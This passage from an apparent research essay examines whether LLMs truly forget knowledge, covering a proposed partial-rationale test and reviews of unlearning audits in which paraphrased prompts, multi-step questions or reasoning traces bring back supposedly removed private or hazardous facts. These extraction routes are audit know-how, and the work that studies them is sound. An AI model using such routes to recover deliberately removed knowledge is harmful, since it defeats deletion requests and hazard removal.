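Zhang and colleagues call the first stage pseudo-forgetting and the second actual forgetting. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they use "pseudo-forgetting" to mean that a model has become less familiar with the style of its pretraining text but has kept its general knowledge. Restoring a model's familiarity with web text might not help it recognise a sentence-inference instruction.

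The boundary between the two stages is also uncertain. The 7B model's scores on one test all fell between roughly 41% and 47%, so the differences are small. The researchers do not report giving the base models the same extra web text, a comparison that would show whether the text alone raises or lowers scores. A model that stays below its old level after one kind of retraining might also recover after another.

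### Hidden and erased knowledge in the same model

The results for OLMo 2 on invented people show that accuracy can be misleading. Between steps 80 and 400, recall of the old facts rose from 28% to 38%, so the model seemed to be recovering. But the share it could recall after the edit fell from 77% to 70%. The model was regaining access to some facts while gradually losing others.

At step 80, the model had lost 59 of its original 87 percentage points, and the edit restored 49 of them, about 83% of the loss. At step 400, it restored 32 of 49 lost points, about 65%. The rest may have been erased, or this edit may not have reached it. The same model had both hidden facts and facts that the edit couldn't recover, and the proportions changed during training.

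Something similar may happen with skills. When Zheng et al. trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, accuracy on some earlier tasks dropped, occasionally to zero, and then rebounded as training continued. The partial-rationale test might give quite different results before and after such a rebound, even if the underlying skill had barely changed.

Sun and colleagues tested each model once, at the end of the sequence. Suppose a model recovers to 60% accuracy on MNLI at k = 0.2. Its ability to compare sentences might be weaker overall, or it might have lost that ability for some kinds of sentence pair and kept it for others. The ability might also be intact but hard to trigger at that point in training. One recovery rate at one checkpoint is consistent with all three explanations, so it isn't enough to classify the whole task as forgotten or pseudo-forgotten. Results for individual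 questions at several checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

The common shift might contribute to the errors Sun and colleagues observed. In one of their task orders, training ended with questions whose answers were all topics, much as the answers about the new people all came from one half of the possible answers. A shift towards topic names could explain why a model answers a sentence-inference question with "Health and Wellness". No one seems to have tested this, and Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than skills.

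### Calibrating the partial-rationale test

Invented data could show how often the partial-rationale test is wrong, because the experimenter would know which knowledge the model had and which it had never learned. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Invent a large group of people with random birth years. Teach a model about half of them and never mention the others.
2. Teach it to work out, with a rationale, how many years apart two people were born. Keep some of the people it knows for testing.
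3. Train it on new facts until it stops answering such questions correctly.
4. Retrain a copy on some of the old questions and test it on the people kept aside, to confirm that it still has their birth years.
5. Run the partial-rationale test on the model from step 3, once with the people kept aside and once with people it never learned about.

For two invented people, the rationale might be: "To find the gap, take each birth year and subtract. Anna Reed was born in 1952. Carl Moss was born in 1987. The gap is 35." At k = 0.2, the prefix is "To find the gap, take", which states the task but neither birth year. At k = 0.9, the prefix contains both years and leaves only the subtraction to be done. A model that knows nothing about either person should fail at k = 0.2 and often succeed at k = 0.9.

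The odds formula uses these two success rates. Suppose that at k = 0.2 the model correctly answers 70% of the questions about people it still knows and 2% of those about people it never learned about. If the knowledge was equally likely to have survived or not before the test, a correct answer would raise the probability that it survived from 50% to 97%. If the rates at k = 0.9 were 98% and 95%, a correct answer would raise it only to 51%.

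The experimenter could also repeat the test throughout the collapse, recovery and erosion. If the test measures whether the facts survive, its score at low k should stay high during the collapse, when the facts are hidden, and fall only as they erode. If the score instead falls and rises with ordinary accuracy, the test measures how easily the model can reach its knowledge, and a low score would not show that the knowledge is gone.

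Error rates measured with birth years might not apply to sentence inference, which depends less on recalling facts. A closer comparison would be to teach an invented labelling rule to one copy of a model and not to another. But retraining on old examples could teach the rule from scratch, so it would show that some of the rule had survived only if the first copy learned it much faster than the second.

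## Can the test tell whether knowledge was removed on purpose?

Developers sometimes want a model to forget. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Those data are the forget set, and the rest of the training data are the retain set. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) accordingly compares the result with a model trained on the retain set alone. Training such a model from scratch for every request would cost too much, so most methods adjust the existing weights to reduce a combined loss:

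total loss = forget loss + γ × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model no longer reproduces the forget set. The retain loss is low when the model behaves as before on everything else, and γ sets the balance between the two losses.

Someone may ask a company to delete their private details, or a developer may want to remove knowledge that would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a model passes the test but still has the knowledge, the private details may surface later, or the developer may release a dangerous model. If a model fails the test after losing the knowledge, the developer may keep training it and needlessly damage its other abilities. Recovering knowledge was a good result in the forgetting experiment, but after unlearning it means that the removal failed.

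### Why a wrong answer is weak evidence

As with ordinary forgetting, a wrong answer may mean the knowledge is hidden or gone. Unlearning makes this harder to judge because the training often targets the same wording the test later uses. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined models that seemed to match a retrained reference model on the wordings used in unlearning. On new paraphrases, these models still predicted the facts much better than a model that had never learned them. The paraphrase test rejected 77% to 87% of the models produced by methods that train against particular wordings.

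Other evaluations had similar results. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the prompt brought back much supposedly removed knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that removed facts can also show up in answers to multi-step questions. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), the internal states of a Llama model still contained up to 0.41 bits of information about which data belonged to the forget set, even though standard scores suggested success. The model therefore still differed from one that had never seen the facts, though it may not have been able to state them.

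### What remains in the reasoning

Models that reason before they answer can reveal a fact in their reasoning and then leave it out of the answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, measured this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, each with four options. They used RMU, an older method that pushes a model's internal response to the forget set towards random numbers. OpenAI's o3-mini then read each question, the correct option and the model's reasoning, and put the reasoning in one of four categories:

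1. It is irrelevant, repetitive or uninformative.
2. It adds facts or inferences relevant to the question or answer.
3. It correctly rules out at least one wrong option.
4. It indicates, supports or analyses the correct option.

The researchers count everything except category 1 as a leak. They also tested their own method, R²MU, which applies the same kind of disruption to the reasoning:

| Model | Method | Correct final answers | Reasoning that leaks |
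|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | before unlearning | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | R²MU | 30.9% | 1.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | before unlearning | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| 14 billion parameters | RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | R²MU | 30.7% | 0.0% |

After RMU, both models scored only slightly above the 25% expected by chance, yet between a fifth and a third of their reasoning still leaked. In two published examples, the model reached the correct option in its reasoning but then gave a different letter. This resembles the question about the northerner's cloak and hat, where the model compared the texts correctly but chose the wrong label.

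These leak rates don't directly measure surviving hazardous knowledge. A model that discusses all four options will analyse the correct one even if it doesn't know which is correct, and some relevant facts are ordinary biology. Wang and colleagues don't report a leak rate for a model that never learned the hazardous material, so we can't tell how much of the 19.7% such a model would produce. The near-zero rates for R²MU are also ambiguous. Its published examples are strings of disconnected words, which fall into category 1 along with irrelevant reasoning. They contain no hazardous information, but a model can write gibberish about a subject it still knows.

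*R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) avoided the problem of general knowledge by using 200 invented authors. The researchers taught a model 20 questions about each author, with reasoning and answers, and then tried to make it forget some of the authors. One method trained the model to answer "I don't know" but did not target its reasoning. With 1% of the data in the forget set, this method scored 0.918 for forgetting in the answers and 0.082 in the reasoning, where 1 is complete forgetting. Training on reasoning that itself ends in uncertainty scored 0.675 for the answers and 0.535 for the reasoning. Results also depended on how much the model reasoned. One method seemed completely successful under normal conditions, but when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning, it still gave many of the answers it was supposed to have forgotten.

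Even with invented authors, a score of 1 is the wrong target, because part of the answer score comes from word overlap with the correct answer. Answers often repeat words from the question, so a model that knows nothing about the authors still produces some of the words in the correct answer. The model's overlap was 0.40 before it had learned anything about the authors and 0.74 afterwards.

### Current scores, and what they reward

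*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) reports some of the best scores so far on these invented authors. A small classifier checks each sentence as the model reasons. When a sentence contains a removed fact, the system cuts the reasoning off before that sentence, inserts a fitted input that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. Whether the forget set held 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, no answer revealed a removed fact, and the reasoning scored between 0.977 and 1. R²MU did about as well, but 95% to 100% of its replies were incoherent. No other method scored above 0.675 for answers or 0.768 for reasoning.

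REDaCT doesn't change the weights, so the model still has every fact it had before. A nearly perfect score therefore shows only that the system's output doesn't contain the facts. Maccoby and Wang describe their method as mitigation rather than deletion. Mitigation may be enough for a company that controls how people use its model, but not if the weights are public.

The same researchers found a serious fault in the older score for reasoning, which partly measures how little the new reasoning resembles the original, sentence by sentence. A sensible refusal often loses points because it starts by restating the question, as the original reasoning did. Meaningless text, such as a long row of full stops, scores well because it doesn't resemble the original. On 385 of 400 questions, R²MU's incoherent output did better on the similarity part of the score than REDaCT's coherent refusal. The researchers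 therefore had a language model judge whether the text revealed the fact.

The choice of starting model matters too. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) found that the model released with R-TOFU solved none of a set of school mathematics problems, while the model it was built from solved 61.6%. The released model was also the main test model for REDaCT. REDaCT caused it little further damage, but we learn less from this about how well REDaCT preserves reasoning, because the model was already damaged. In a second model, REDaCT also removed the facts from all answers, with a reasoning score of 0.975.

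### A gap that comes from the measurement

A removed fact can be missing from a model's answers but still appear in its reasoning. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested whether this difference measures hidden memory. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short biographies of 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase. The model learned to restate the biography in its reasoning before answering. The researchers then applied unlearning to the answers only, so nothing trained the model to stop restating the biography.

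The model was given the first six words of each phrase, and its reasoning and answer were checked for the complete phrase. Before unlearning, the complete phrase always appeared in both. Afterwards, it appeared in the reasoning 83% of the time and in the answer 60% of the time, a gap of 23 percentage points. In 12 of the 14 cases behind this gap, the answer repeated the opening words and stopped, so unlearning had apparently taught the model to cut its answers short.

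The researchers next replaced the model's reasoning with a short text announcing a fact about the author without stating it, or with nothing. The weights stayed the same. They did this for two models that differed only in the random settings of the training run:

| Reasoning before the answer | Complete phrase in the answer, first run | Complete phrase in the answer, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 60% | 68% |
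| Short supplied text without the fact | 37% | 100% |
| None | 20% | 98% |

The gap between reasoning and answers was similar in the two runs, at 23 and 18 points. But the first model seems to have relied on its own reasoning to produce the phrase, while the second could produce nearly every phrase without reasoning and did worse when it reasoned. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a model remembers.

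In a third model, even the sign of the gap depended on how the scoring program handled replies without the marker that closes the reasoning. The program uses this marker to find the answer, but the model left it out of at least 60% of its replies. In those cases the program treated the whole reply as the answer, and it reported a gap of −92 points. Treating the whole reply as reasoning would have given +92 points for the same text.

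Li and colleagues conclude that a gap neither proves hidden memory nor rules it out. But removed content that appears in the reasoning still matters, because for someone who wanted their details deleted, the removal has failed. In one case, the question gave only an invented author's name and the title of a novel, and the reasoning added the author's birthplace and date of birth. These details must have come from the weights, even if the model was only repeating a text it had memorized.

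### Reasoning supplied by the tester

All of this leaked content appeared in reasoning that the model wrote itself. A removed fact that appears in such reasoning is good evidence that the model still knows it, provided the fact is hard to guess and wasn't in the question. In the partial-rationale test, the tester writes the beginning of the reasoning, so a fact that appears in that part is not evidence of what the model knows.

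As of early December 2026, no study appears to have applied the partial-rationale test to unlearned models. Li and colleagues came closest by supplying short texts, but these contained no part of a solution, and the model had to answer at once instead of continuing the reasoning. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) places passages of different lengths before the question, taken from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. Comparing related with unrelated passages is a useful control, but neither kind gives the model the start of a rationale.

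Leakage is a bigger problem for a deleted fact than for a skill, because a rationale for a fact mostly states the fact itself or closely related facts. Suppose a developer has removed the biography of Mira Tolland, an invented botanist born in Bergen, and asks the model where she was born. A 29-word rationale might be: "The question asks where Mira Tolland was born. I should recall her early life. Her family lived in Norway's second-largest city when she was born. That city is Bergen."

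| k | End of the prefix | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | "was born. I should recall" | yes, because it adds nothing about her |
| 0.8 | "in Norway's second-largest city when she" | no, because general knowledge of Norway gives the answer |

The longer prefix doesn't name Bergen, but a model with no knowledge of Tolland could still complete it. The shorter prefix avoids this problem because it contains almost no information, but using it is then little different from asking the question directly. For many facts, there may be no useful length in between.

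Unlearning is defined by comparison with a model trained without the forget set, so that model is the right control. It is easy to build when the facts are about invented people. If the unlearned model did much better than the control at k = 0.4, some of the facts would clearly have survived.

The test can show that a removal failed, but it can't prove that the facts are gone. Low scores for both models at k = 0.4 would be encouraging, but another wording might still bring the facts out, or unlearning might have damaged the model more generally. In the first run by Li and colleagues, accuracy on 60 unrelated general-knowledge questions fell from 72% to 47%.

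Dangerous knowledge is also harder to test for, because a correct rationale would contain some of the material the developer wanted to remove. Testers could instead teach a model harmless invented procedures and then remove them. They would still have to show that a removal method that works on these procedures also works on knowledge the model picked up from many sources in pretraining.
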